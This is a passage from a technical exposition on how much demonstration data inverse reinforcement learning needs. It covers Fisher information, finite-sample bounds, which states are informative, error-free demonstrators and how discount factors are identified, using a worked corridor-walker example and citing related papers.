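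Proofs have to cover nearly deterministic behaviour. Bergerault and colleagues guarantee their method's performance only after a warm-up phase, whose length grows roughly as exp(2ηS), where S is the maximum size of the weight vector. With η = 10 and S = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. The corridor needed 245 choices at the same η, so the warm-up length, which is set for the worst case, is a poor estimate of how much data is ordinarily needed. The researchers say that in practice the method can run with a shorter warm-up or none if a small constant is added to the information matrix to make it invertible.

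That constant is a form of regularisation, which keeps estimates finite by pulling them towards a preferred value. A Bayesian prior does the same. Suppose the observer of the corridor starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which carries about as much information as ten choices. After ten real choices, the estimate is roughly halfway between 0.5 and the estimate from the data alone. The prior makes it too low by 0.25 on average but reduces its random error to 0.25, so the combined RMS error is about 0.35 instead of 0.49. After 245 choices, the prior shifts the estimate by only 0.02.

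A more confident prior can heavily bias the estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as 245 observed choices. After 245 actual choices, the estimate still averages about 0.75, and it takes about 2,200 to reduce the bias to 0.05. The bias eventually shrinks as 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√n, provided the observer does not strengthen the prior as the data grow.

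Regularisation can also prevent learning entirely. Vroman combined IRL with standard regression programs and found that, on small data sets, the regularised ones could return the same reward after every update. These data sets had too few states to rule out chance as the cause of the differences between states.

### A guarantee for finite samples

Classical statistics gives the square-root law as n goes to infinity, but not how large n must be for it to hold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a finite-sample version. They assume that the reward is linear in k known features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the learner knows the transition probabilities and η. They also assume that the trajectories are independent and that every combination of weights has some effect on behaviour. Unlike some earlier guarantees, theirs does not require the demonstrations to cover every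 state.

The learner chooses the reward weights that minimize the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the demonstrations. If those weights lie inside the permitted range, the resulting policy collects, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrations. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

Let I be the Fisher information in one trajectory, λ its smallest eigenvalue (the information about the worst-determined combination of weights), B a bound on the feature totals, and n the number of trajectories. For a softmax demonstrator whose actions have certain outcomes, their theorem can be written as

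(ŵ − w)ᵀ I (ŵ − w) ≤ C [k log(1/δ)/n + η²B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The left side is the squared weight error, with each combination of weights counted according to its effect on behaviour. Dividing the right side by λ gives a bound on the ordinary squared error. The first term on the right reproduces the square-root law, and the second becomes negligible as n grows. The theorem applies once n exceeds a threshold proportional to η²B²k log(1/δ)/λ, so it also requires more data when some combination of weights barely affects behaviour.

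The main theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but the proof contains explicit ones. For the walker one step from the target, 95% confidence that the error is below 0.1 requires about 940 choices according to the large-sample formula and about 9,100 according to the constants in the proof, which give no guarantee at all below about 650 choices. The theorem therefore confirms the rate, but someone planning an experiment would get a more realistic sample size from the Fisher information and a simulation. The paper contains no experiments, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that empirical work is needed to see how the results carry over to practical problems.

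They also prove that no estimator can beat this rate when each action's outcome is certain. Even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in some tiny region, once n is large enough, every method has at least a 50% chance of a squared error of order k/n or more, measured in the same way, for some weights in that region.

Random transitions make the problem harder. A demonstrator may collect more of a feature than usual through luck, and a learner that matches feature totals attributes some of this luck to preference. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so it should avoid the extra noise, but its likelihood can have several peaks. In one small example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compute the negative log-likelihood of a single trajectory for two sets of weights and get 1.29 and 1.48. It is 1.64 for the weights halfway between the two sets, so a search that only moves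 to lower values could get stuck on the wrong side. Nobody knows yet whether an algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast in this setting.

The guarantee also holds for demonstrators that do not follow the model, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which may not be the true ones. Much the same happens under Rothkopf and Ballard's split rule.

### Why behaviour can improve faster than the weights

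Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how well the estimated weights predict behaviour. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by predicting trajectories with the estimated weights instead of the true ones. The divergence falls as 1/n, while the weight error falls as 1/√n.

The two rates describe the same estimate. The true weights give the best possible predictions, so the loss is lowest there and its curve is flat. Near this minimum, an error of e in a single weight raises the loss by about ½Ie². Since e² is typically 1/(nI), the average increase is about 1/(2n). In the corridor, estimating a true weight of 1 as 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.0021 per choice. Estimating it as 0.95 halves the error and reduces the divergence to 0.0005, about a quarter as much.

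The information I cancels out, so with k weights the average loss for large n is about k/(2n), however badly the data determine some of the weights. In the example with ρ = 0.99, the observer needed 50 times as many choices to estimate the two weights, but would need no extra data to predict the next step. If the observer can barely see the effect of a combination of weights, getting that combination wrong barely affects the predictions. A learner can therefore predict a demonstrator's behaviour very well long before it knows the weights.

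Policy loss also falls as 1/n if it includes the bonus for randomness, because it then equals the KL divergence from the learner's trajectories to the demonstrator's, divided by η. Without the bonus, the gap in reward between a softmax demonstrator and its imitator generally shrinks only as 1/√n. In the corridor, an imitator with an estimated weight of 0.9 earns 0.0044 units less per choice than the demonstrator, and one with 0.95 earns 0.0021 less, so halving the weight error only about halves the gap. An imitator that overestimates the weight earns more than the demonstrator because it makes fewer mistakes.

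If an agent always takes the best action under its estimate, and the true weights clearly favour one action, its loss drops to zero as soon as the estimate favours that action too, as in the two-target corridor. Choosing correctly is harder when the true weights only slightly favour one action. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in the hardest games, the reward a leader loses by planning with an estimate of the follower's reward cannot fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of responses observed. In their proof, the follower's reward depends on only one of many features, and the size of that feature's weight shrinks as 1/√n. So however much data the leader collects, there is a game in which the weight is still barely detectable.

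*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to a setting where the learner does not know the transition probabilities. It studies adversarial imitation learning, in which a learner alternates between finding a reward that distinguishes its own behaviour from the expert's and improving its policy under that reward. The algorithm penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. With N expert trajectories and K practice runs of its own, the error is at most of order 1/N + 1/K, up to logarithmic factors. As in the earlier result, the fast rate applies to an objective that includes the penalties. The earlier guarantees that Zhou and colleagues list for the plain gap in reward, covering general problems and experts whose actions are partly random, need four times as many trajectories to halve that gap. The new result does not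 bound the difference between the learned reward and the expert's true one.

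## Why do some states reveal more about the weights than others?

The corridor calculations so far mostly kept the walker in one spot. In a real record, its position changes with every step, and so does the Fisher information in each choice. One choice can contain several hundred times as much information about the weights as another choice by the same walker.

### Close calls and foregone conclusions

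Suppose the walker has one goal and two actions. Let g be the gap between the two actions' Q-values when the reward is one, and let x = ηwg be that gap scaled by the inverse temperature η and the weight w. The walker takes the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sensitivity of a state is the rate at which this probability changes with the weight, which here is ηg × p(1−p). With two actions, the Fisher information in one choice is η²g²p(1−p). An observer who cares about the percentage error in the weight can multiply this by w², which leaves a function of x alone:

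x²p(1−p)

The number of choices needed for a standard error of 10% of the weight is 100 divided by this quantity.

| Scaled gap x | Better action taken | x²p(1−p) | Choices for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 | 4,660 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

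The weight has little effect on the choice when the actions are nearly equally good. At x = 0.1, doubling the weight raises how often the walker picks the better action only from 52.5% to 55%. If one action is much better, the weight affects only how rare mistakes are, and at x = 10 the walker makes about one mistake in 22,000 choices.

The curve peaks near x = 2.4, where 10% precision takes about 228 choices. No state can do better with two actions and one goal. The peak is fairly broad, so any state where the walker takes the better action between about 75% and 99% of the time provides at least half as much information as the best one. The state one step from the target, with x = 1.9 and 245 choices, is already close to ideal, but x shrinks as the target gets farther away.

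How much a state reveals also depends on the walker's weights. If the target is worth only 0.1 to the walker instead of 1, x falls to 0.19 at the same spot, and 10% precision takes about 11,200 choices. An absolute standard error of 0.1 takes only about 112, fewer than for the walker with a weight of 1. An observer can therefore establish from relatively few choices that a weight is small, but needs many more to tell whether it is 0.10 or 0.12.

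### Goals that pull in different directions

With two goals, the observer also wants to know how the total weight divides between them. Call the weights w and 1 − w, and let g_A and g_B be the gaps between the same two actions for each goal. The scaled gap is now x = η[wg_A + (1 − w)g_B], and the information about w is

η²(g_A − g_B)²p(1−p)

Suppose w = 0.5, η = 10 and γ = 0.9, with target A one step to the walker's left and target B one step to its right. A step to the left has a gap of +0.19 for A and −0.19 for B. With equal weights the gaps cancel, so the walker goes each way half the time. Estimating w with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 111 choices from this state.

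If both targets are instead on the left, with A one step away and B three, the gaps are +0.19 and about +0.15. The walker then steps left between 82% and 87% of the time whatever w is, and reaching the same standard error takes about 19,000 choices. One choice between opposing targets gives as much information about w as roughly 170 choices between targets on the same side. Most of that ratio comes from the difference between the gaps, which the formula squares. The difference is 0.38 for opposing targets and 0.04 for targets on the same side.

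A state where the choice affects only one goal requires an intermediate number of choices. With gaps of +0.19 and 0, about 550 are enough, but only if the observer knows η. If the true η is 10 and the observer assumes 5, even unlimited choices from this state give an estimate of 1 for w instead of 0.5. The state with both targets on the same side gives 4.75, which is impossible. The state with opposing targets still gives 0.5, because a walker that goes each way half the time must value the two targets equally, however reliable it is.

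Relative weights are hard to learn except in states where goals conflict. On a sidewalk, goals conflict when an obstacle is on the path or a target is off it.

### States that the walker seldom enters

A state's contribution to a record is its information per choice multiplied by the number of visits. In the example, a choice between opposing targets carries 3.61 units of information and a choice between targets on the same side carries 0.021. If 1% of the walker's choices are between opposing targets and the rest are between targets on the same side, the opposing-target choices supply almost two thirds of the information, and the observer needs about 7,000 choices instead of the 19,000 needed without them. If only 0.1% are between opposing targets, they supply 15% of the information, and the observer needs about 16,000 choices.

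How long it takes to see the rare states at all is a separate problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, estimate a reward for every state and action from a batch of trajectories. If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, one visit is enough to learn what it does there, so the learner only has to see every state that the expert ever enters. Let S be the number of those states, q the probability that one trajectory visits the rarest of them, and δ the acceptable risk of missing any. The chance that N trajectories all miss a given state is at most (1 − q)^N, which is less than e^(−qN). Adding this up over S states and requiring the total to be no more than δ gives

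N ≥ log(S/δ)/q

With 121 states, a 5% risk and a 1% visit probability, N is about 780 trajectories. The number of states has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds only about 70 trajectories, whereas halving the visit probability doubles N. Longer trajectories raise the visit probability, but each one requires more observations. At 300 pairs each, 780 trajectories contain about 234,000 pairs.

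For a softmax expert, the learner needs more than one visit per state because it has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. The number of trajectories in Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee then also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed anywhere in the reward table, and with one over the probability of the rarest action. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and a rarest action taken 5% of the time, the guarantee requires about 870 million trajectories, a worst-case figure for a full table of rewards.

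An observer estimating a short list of weights needs far less data, because the same weights apply in every state. A choice near one obstacle also provides information about how the walker will treat the next, so the observer needs to see enough informative states but not all of them. Each of Rothkopf and Ballard's modules has 121 states, as in the example. A single walk of 300 steps could not cover them thoroughly, yet their estimates were usually reasonable.

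This helps explain why the estimates went wrong with fewer than about 20 objects on the walkway. Which states the walker missed probably matters more than how many distinct states it visited. On a nearly empty sidewalk, the walker takes most of its steps in states where the actions barely differ in how well they serve the target or obstacle goal, so x is close to zero for that goal.

Conflicts become rare even faster than encounters, because a conflict between a target and an obstacle requires both to be close at the same time. If the objects are scattered independently, halving the number of targets roughly halves these conflicts, and halving both kinds of object leaves about a quarter of them. Three hundred steps on a crowded sidewalk can therefore reveal much more about the weights than 300 steps on an empty one.

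### A walker who never errs

If the demonstrator always takes the best action, each observation rules out some weights completely. The curve x²p(1−p) doesn't apply in this case because the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the constraint for a linear reward. Let μ(s,a) be the list of discounted feature totals that the demonstrator expects after taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the demonstrator takes a, then for every alternative b

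w · [μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)] ≥ 0

The weights that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through zero. After several observations, the admissible weights are those that lie in all the half-spaces.

In the corridor with targets A and B eight steps apart, the weights sum to one, so each half-space reduces to a limit on w_A. Every position has a tipping weight, the value of w_A at which the best step flips from B to A. It rises from 0.347 right beside A to 0.653 right beside B. If the true weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the walker goes to A from the position five steps from A, where the tipping weight is 0.552. It goes to B from the next position, six steps from A, where the tipping weight is 0.604. These two observations place w_A between 0.552 and 0.604. The other five positions give looser limits, and seeing the walker in any position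 again adds no information.

The one exception to the rule about repetition occurs when two actions are equally good, because a demonstrator who never errs may then take one on one visit and the other on the next. The half-spaces of weights consistent with each choice overlap only on their shared boundary. For example, a walker that sometimes goes to A and sometimes to B from the halfway point must have w_A = 0.5 exactly.

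Brown and Niekum give an example in which the starting point determines what an observer can learn. The demonstrator crosses a grid of six white and grey cells to reach an exit in the upper left corner. From one starting cell, its route shows that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two weights could still be equal. From the top right cell, it avoids the grey cell, and that single trajectory rules out every reward that the complete policy would.

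Most observations are redundant in larger problems too. In 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, an average of about 17 state-action pairs was enough for a learner to choose the right action in more than 99% of cells. Brown and Niekum used the true reward to select those pairs, so ordinary demonstrations would need more. They also measured success by the learner's actions, so the 17 pairs may not determine the weights precisely.

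The corridor has only seven tipping weights, so the interval stops shrinking once the observer has seen the two positions on either side of the true value, but it can keep shrinking if new situations keep arriving. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so each patient's probability is a tipping point. The observer can therefore place c between the highest probability among the untreated patients and the lowest among the treated ones.

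To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer needs at most

log(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the patients' probabilities are spread around c. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Being within 0.005 takes 738. Ten times the precision costs ten times the data, whereas a softmax demonstrator would require a hundred times as much. The error is smaller than usual because it depends on the patient closest to the threshold, and with ten times as many patients the closest one is typically ten times closer. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

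The other patients reveal little about c. If every case is obvious, with a probability of either 0 or 1, the doctor's record is the same for every value of c, so no number of decisions will identify c.

The fast rate also depends on knowing what information the doctor uses. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor ignores, the same bound holds with adjusted tipping points. If the observer has to work that out, the number of decisions required for Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee grows as 1/ε², much as in the square-root law for softmax choices.

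### Do mistakes add information?

When the walker follows a softmax policy, more positions provide information about the weights, and repeated visits keep adding to it. The table shows the Fisher information about w_A from one choice at each position in the two-target corridor, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Steps from A | Tipping weight | Information, η = 10 | Information, η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
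| 1 | 0.347 | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.448 | 1.85 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.88 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 1.93 | 129 |
| 6 | 0.604 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 7 | 0.653 | 2.10 | 123 |

At η = 10, all seven positions are about equally informative. At η = 100, the walker rarely errs except near its tipping point, and one choice six steps from A provides as much information as about 370 choices right beside A. As η rises, choices near the tipping point become more informative, but the range of informative positions narrows. For a walker who never errs, only the two positions on either side of the true weight matter.

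The midpoint of the interval that an error-free walker's choices leave is 0.578, so an observer who uses it as the estimate is off by 0.022. Two well-placed observations are enough to reach this estimate, and more data won't improve it. For a walker with η = 10, the observer needs about 1,100 choices to get a standard error of the same size, but that error keeps shrinking with more data.

A walker's mistakes add the most information when its choice would otherwise be nearly certain in every available state, but in other cases they can reduce it. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and equal time in all seven positions, the more reliable walker (η = 100) provides about 38 times as much information per choice as the less reliable one (η = 10). If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, however, no position has a tipping weight near the truth. The most informative position for the more reliable walker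 is right beside B, where a choice carries 0.64 units, compared with 1.87 for the less reliable walker.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves an extreme version of this. Its example has one state with two actions, one with reward θ, a positive whole number, and the other with reward zero. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so its behaviour contains no information about θ. A softmax demonstrator takes the first action with a probability that is different for every θ, so knowing that probability exactly is enough to work out θ.

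The proof concerns the complete policy, which a finite record may approximate poorly. With an inverse temperature of 1, the demonstrator errs about once in 8,100 choices if θ = 9 and once in 22,000 if θ = 10. In 100,000 choices, the observer would expect about 12 mistakes if θ = 9 and 4 or 5 if θ = 10, and would still sometimes confuse the two values. Demonstrations can in principle distinguish them, but the curve x²p(1−p) shows how much data this takes.

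Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and softmax noise, in small random decision problems with 64 possible rewards. They gave the observer the correct model of the demonstrator and up to 30 state-action pairs. For every kind except loss aversion, at least one setting led to better inference than a rational demonstrator did. But many other settings made inference worse, and they picked the best setting of each kind from the same results, so the simulations don't show that irrationality usually helps.

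Their driving example shows how a bias can help without any randomness. A driver wants to move into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up its speed, and the observer considers four possible weights on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead makes much the same manoeuvre under all four, so the observer gains almost nothing (0.004 on a logarithmic scale where full knowledge would be 1.386). A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake when the weight on speed is high enough, and merges otherwise. The observer then gains 0.696, about enough to divide four equally likely weights into two pairs. With a driver who plans five steps ahead, the observer gains 0.562, which matches separating one weight from the other three. Planning fewer steps ahead helps here because the weight at which the driver's behaviour changes then falls between the weights that the observer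 is trying to tell apart.

All this requires a good model of the demonstrator's errors. When Chan and colleagues modeled biased demonstrators as softmax ones, the estimates could be worse than the prior alone. Modeling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often good enough. All their demonstrators were simulated.

A weaker demonstrator can also provide information that a perfect one cannot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the observer sees an optimal expert and several weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how much reward each weaker expert loses. The optimal expert shows which action is better, and a weaker expert who takes a different action shows that the difference in reward is no larger than that expert's limit.

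In the corridor with true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect walker goes to A from every position, which shows only that w_A is at least 0.653. Suppose a second walker does the same except when it is right beside B, where it goes to B instead, and the observer knows that it never loses more than 0.4 compared with the best choice. From that position, going to A is worth 0.531w_A and going to B is worth 1 − w_A. The difference is at most 0.4, so w_A is at most 0.914. The second walker would add nothing if it made the same choices as the first, or if the limit on its losses were very loose.

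Poiani and colleagues show that, in the worst case, estimating the full set of compatible rewards with this extra precision takes at least as many observations as using the optimal expert alone. It can take many more if the weaker experts spread their choices over many actions, because the learner then has to estimate small probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes the need for an optimal expert and gives two guarantees for recovering the set of rewards under which the optimal policy would be best. One requires behaviour close to optimal, and the other requires the imperfect demonstrators together to cover enough of the problem.

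## Why do distant rewards need more data?

A distant reward changes the walker's Q-values only slightly, so choices made far from the reward provide little information about its weight. In the corridor, discounting determines the size of this effect.

Let d be the walker's distance from the target before it steps. A step towards the target leaves d − 1 steps to go, and a step away leaves d + 1. For a reward of one, the gap between the two Q-values is

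γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1) = γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²)

Each extra step of distance multiplies the gap by γ. The Fisher information in a choice is η² times the squared gap times p(1−p), where p is the probability of the better step. When the gap is small, p is close to 0.5 and p(1−p) stays close to its maximum of 0.25. Each extra step then multiplies the information by γ², so the data needed for a given precision grow by a factor of 1/γ². With γ = 0.9, that is 23% more data for each extra step, or 8.2 times as much for ten steps.

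With η = 10 and a weight of 1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 245 choices one step from the target, 1,015 at 11 steps and 7,600 at 21. The first increase is only 4.1-fold, while the second is 7.5-fold, close to the prediction. The first is smaller because the walker takes the better step 87% of the time at one step from the target but 66% of the time at 11 steps, which raises p(1−p) from 0.113 to 0.224. This offsets about half of the loss from the smaller gap. Between 11 and 21 steps, p(1−p) rises little because it is already near its maximum.

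For a very reliable walker, some distance from the target reduces the data needed. At η = 50, the observer needs about 14,800 choices right beside the target, but only 228 at 14 steps, where the walker errs about 8% of the time. Beyond that, the number rises again, to about 4,700 at 34 steps.

The early choices in a long approach therefore add less information than the later ones. Suppose that η is 10 again and each record contains one choice at every distance from 20 steps down to 1. The last ten choices supply 84% of the information. An observer needs about 33 of these records for a standard error of 0.1, or about 39 if each record has only the last ten choices. Including the first ten choices doubles the number of state-action pairs per record but reduces the number of records needed by only about six.

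### How steeply people discount

In the virtual-reality study, Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate discount factor for each goal. These are the averages for the task with all three goals, with the number of steps over which a reward loses half its value and the effect of five extra steps on the data requirement when gaps are small:

| Goal | Discount factor | Steps to half value | Data multiplier for five extra steps |
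|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.768 | 2.6 | 14 |
| Obstacles | 0.679 | 1.8 | 48 |
| Path | 0.936 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

The researchers divided the room into cells 57 centimetres wide, about the length of a step in virtual reality. If one cell counts as one step, five steps are just under three metres. A discount factor applies per step, so it is hard to interpret without the step length. Rothkopf and Ballard's simulated walker moved about 13 centimetres per step, so it would need a discount factor of 0.94 to discount targets as steeply per metre as these people did.

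The multipliers are rough for any one person. The standard error for obstacles, 0.019 across 25 people, implies a standard deviation between people of about 0.095. A person one standard deviation above the average has a multiplier of 13, and a person one standard deviation below has one of about 217. Some of that spread is estimation error.

A high discount factor makes distant choices more informative and nearby ones less informative, because a patient walker loses little by stepping away and coming back. Suppose an obstacle and a point on the path had equal weights, but the path point had the higher discount factor. A choice one step from the obstacle would give about 19 times as much information about the obstacle's weight as a choice one step from the path point would give about the path point's weight. At distances of six steps or more, the path choice would be more informative. Zhang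 and colleagues modelled the path as a chain of waypoints, so a person usually had one nearby.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Distance matters so much in the corridor partly because the walker can correct a wrong step, so stepping away from the target only delays the reward by two steps. At a fork where one branch leads a step closer to the target and the other makes the target unreachable, the gap in value between the two choices is the whole discounted reward, γ^(d−1), instead of the fraction 1 − γ² of it.

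With γ = 0.9, the gap at the fork is 5.3 times the gap for a reversible step from the same distance, so when gaps are small, a choice at the fork carries about 28 times as much information. If turning into the branch takes a step but brings the walker no closer, the gap at the fork is γ^d and the information ratio is about 22. The table shows the number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.1, with η = 10 and a weight of 1.

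| Steps to the target | Reversible step | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 22,000 |
| 11 | 1,015 | 286 |
| 21 | 7,600 | 384 |
| 31 | 61,800 | 2,330 |

Right beside the target, choices at the fork provide little information because the walker almost never gets them wrong. At 21 steps, the fork needs fewer than 400 choices, while a reversible step needs 7,600. The data needed at the fork eventually grows by the same factor of 1/γ² per step, but this growth starts much farther from the target. Real walks contain both kinds of choice. Someone who drifts slightly off line can correct this on the next step, but someone who walks past a target has to turn round to collect it.

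Without discounting (γ = 1), a two-step delay does not reduce the target's value, so the reversible gap is zero at every distance and the walker's steps contain no information about the target's weight. At a fork, however, the gap is 1 no matter how far away the target is. Adding a penalty for each step does not help much. The walker then prefers the direct route, but the gap is twice the penalty, so the observer learns about the penalty and not about the target. A deadline can help, because a step away forfeits the target when there is no longer time to come back.

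Random transitions make distance matter more. If 20% of the walker's steps go opposite to the direction it chose, its choice makes less difference and it expects to take longer to arrive. With γ = 0.9, the gap between the Q-values of the two directions is about 0.166 × 0.85^(d−1), so it shrinks with distance as if the discount factor were 0.85. The observer needs about 270 choices when the reward is one step away, 3,800 at 11 steps and 96,000 at 21. A constant chance that the walk ends early has a similar effect. An undiscounted walker that faces a 10% chance of being stopped before each further step has the same Q-values as one with γ = 0.9.

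### Small rewards and short horizons

So far the observer has known the discount factor γ. If γ is unknown, choices from a single distance determine only the product wγ^(d−1)(1 − γ²), so they cannot determine the weight w.

One step from the target, a walker with w = 1 and γ = 0.9 behaves the same as one with w = 0.30 and γ = 0.6, which values the target less but discounts delayed rewards more. At 11 steps, a walker with γ = 0.6 would need a weight of about 17, rather than 0.30, to behave like the first one.

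An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor therefore gets different weights from different distances. If the true γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.8, unlimited data give an estimate of

0.528 × 1.125^(d−1)

for a true weight of 1. That is 0.53 at one step, 0.95 at six and 1.71 at 11. Suppose two goals matter equally to the walker, but the observer always sees it choose one step from the first and 11 steps from the second. The second goal will appear to matter more than three times as much. Assuming too high a discount factor has the opposite effect. With an assumed γ of 0.95, the estimates are 1.95 at one step and 1.13 at 11, so the nearer goal appears more important.

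The same thing can happen if the observer uses one discount factor for goals that people discount differently. If the true discount factors are the averages for obstacles and the path, an observer who assumes 0.9 for both overstates the weight of obstacles relative to the path by a factor of 2.3 from choices three steps away, and understates it by slightly more than half from choices eight steps away. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the discount factors at 0.99, their model predicted single steps only modestly worse but did poorly over whole walks. The weights could be further off than the single-step predictions suggest, because a wrong weight can compensate for a wrong discount factor.

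### Watching from several distances

The weight and the discount factor can be estimated separately if the walker is observed at two distances. Suppose it steps towards the target 87% of the time from one step away and 75.4% of the time from six. The log-odds are 1.90 and 1.12, and the second divided by the first is 0.59. In the corridor this ratio equals γ⁵, so γ = 0.9, and with η = 10 the weight must be 1. The walker with w = 0.30 and γ = 0.6 would also step towards the target 87% of the time from one step away, but only 54% of the time from six.

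The two distances need to be far enough apart. In the next table, half the choices are made one step from the reward and half at a second distance. The target is again a standard error of 0.1 for the weight.

| Second distance | Choices if γ is known | Choices if γ is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 | 66,000 |
| 6 | 312 | 2,740 |
| 11 | 394 | 1,490 |
| 21 | 474 | 2,920 |

Neighbouring positions are nearly useless for telling the two explanations apart because both predict almost the same behaviour there. At 21 steps the predictions differ more, but the walker's choices are so close to random that the observer needs many of them. Of the four distances, 11 steps is the best. Distant choices provide little information about the weight when γ is known, but they become valuable when the observer must also estimate γ.

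If a goal has no weight, its discount factor can't be measured, because the goal doesn't affect what the walker does. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found stable discount factors across tasks for the goals that people were told to pursue, but not for irrelevant ones. For the relevant goals, the discount factors estimated from the simpler tasks were 0.773, 0.689 and 0.928, all within about 0.01 of those from the combined task.

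Economists have studied the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a forward-looking person chooses among a few options with softmax probabilities. An established result is that if payoffs can take any value, then for every discount factor some set of payoffs fits the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore often assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) instead compare states with the same immediate payoff but different prospects. One of their examples is a petrol station's loyalty scheme, in which customers buy more often as they approach a reward. If the purchase itself is worth the same at every points balance, this increase provides information about how customers discount the future.

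The corridor has this structure because the observer already knows that only the target gives a reward. In general, Abbring and Daljord prove only that such a comparison narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, which is finite if values very close to one are excluded. In one of their examples, with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well, because the same choices can come from caring little about a large difference in prospects or a lot about a small one.

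A similar ambiguity arises in the corridor if the weight is known but the observer sees choices from only one distance. Five steps from the target, walkers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.706 both step towards it 78% of the time, the first because it barely minds the delay and the second because it values the distant target less. The observer can tell them apart by also seeing choices from a second distance.

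Other assumptions can take the place of a known reward location. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) uses assumptions about the shape of the payoffs, such as that they always rise with some quantity or rise more and more slowly, to derive equations and inequalities that the discount factor must satisfy. These can determine the discount factor even when they leave the payoffs uncertain.

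Another approach is to observe several experts who share the same reward but have different discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) allow every state to have its own reward and assume that the observer knows each expert's complete softmax policy. They show that with wrong discount factors, either no reward explains the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be false. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried allowed a perfect fit, but about 40% of the resulting rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect fit on a grid with steps of 0.01.

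The third expert helps because each expert adds one equation for every action in every state but only one unknown per state. A real observer would have to estimate the policies from finite records, so many wrong discount factors could also fit within the sampling error.

All these calculations use exponential discounting, which may not describe people well. Abbring and Daljord cite a review in which the data often favoured present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. A common model of this bias multiplies every future reward by an additional factor β. In the corridor, choices made two or more steps from the target then depend only on the product of β and the weight, so only choices right beside the target can separate the two. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead uses problems with a known end date. The way choices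 change as that date approaches determines the payoffs, the discount factor and the present bias, provided that people foresee their own future bias.

The form of discounting also changes how quickly the data requirement grows with distance. If value fell as 1/(1 + kd), where d is the distance and k is a constant, doubling a long distance would multiply the required data by about 16. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies it by about 67.

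### Assuming a shorter horizon than the true one

Assuming the wrong discount factor biases the weights, but it can help a learner imitate the expert. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that learners often chose the expert's action in more states when they assumed a discount factor below the true one. They attribute this to overfitting. With a long horizon, a reward in one state can influence choices in all the others, so a flexible reward function can produce many different policies, including bad ones that happen to match a small data set. A short horizon rules out many of these policies.

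Their theorem bounds the policy loss of a learner that sees N state-action pairs from an expert who never errs. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, S the number of states, R the largest possible reward, and M the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most about

[2R/(1 − γ̂)²] × √(log(SM/δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

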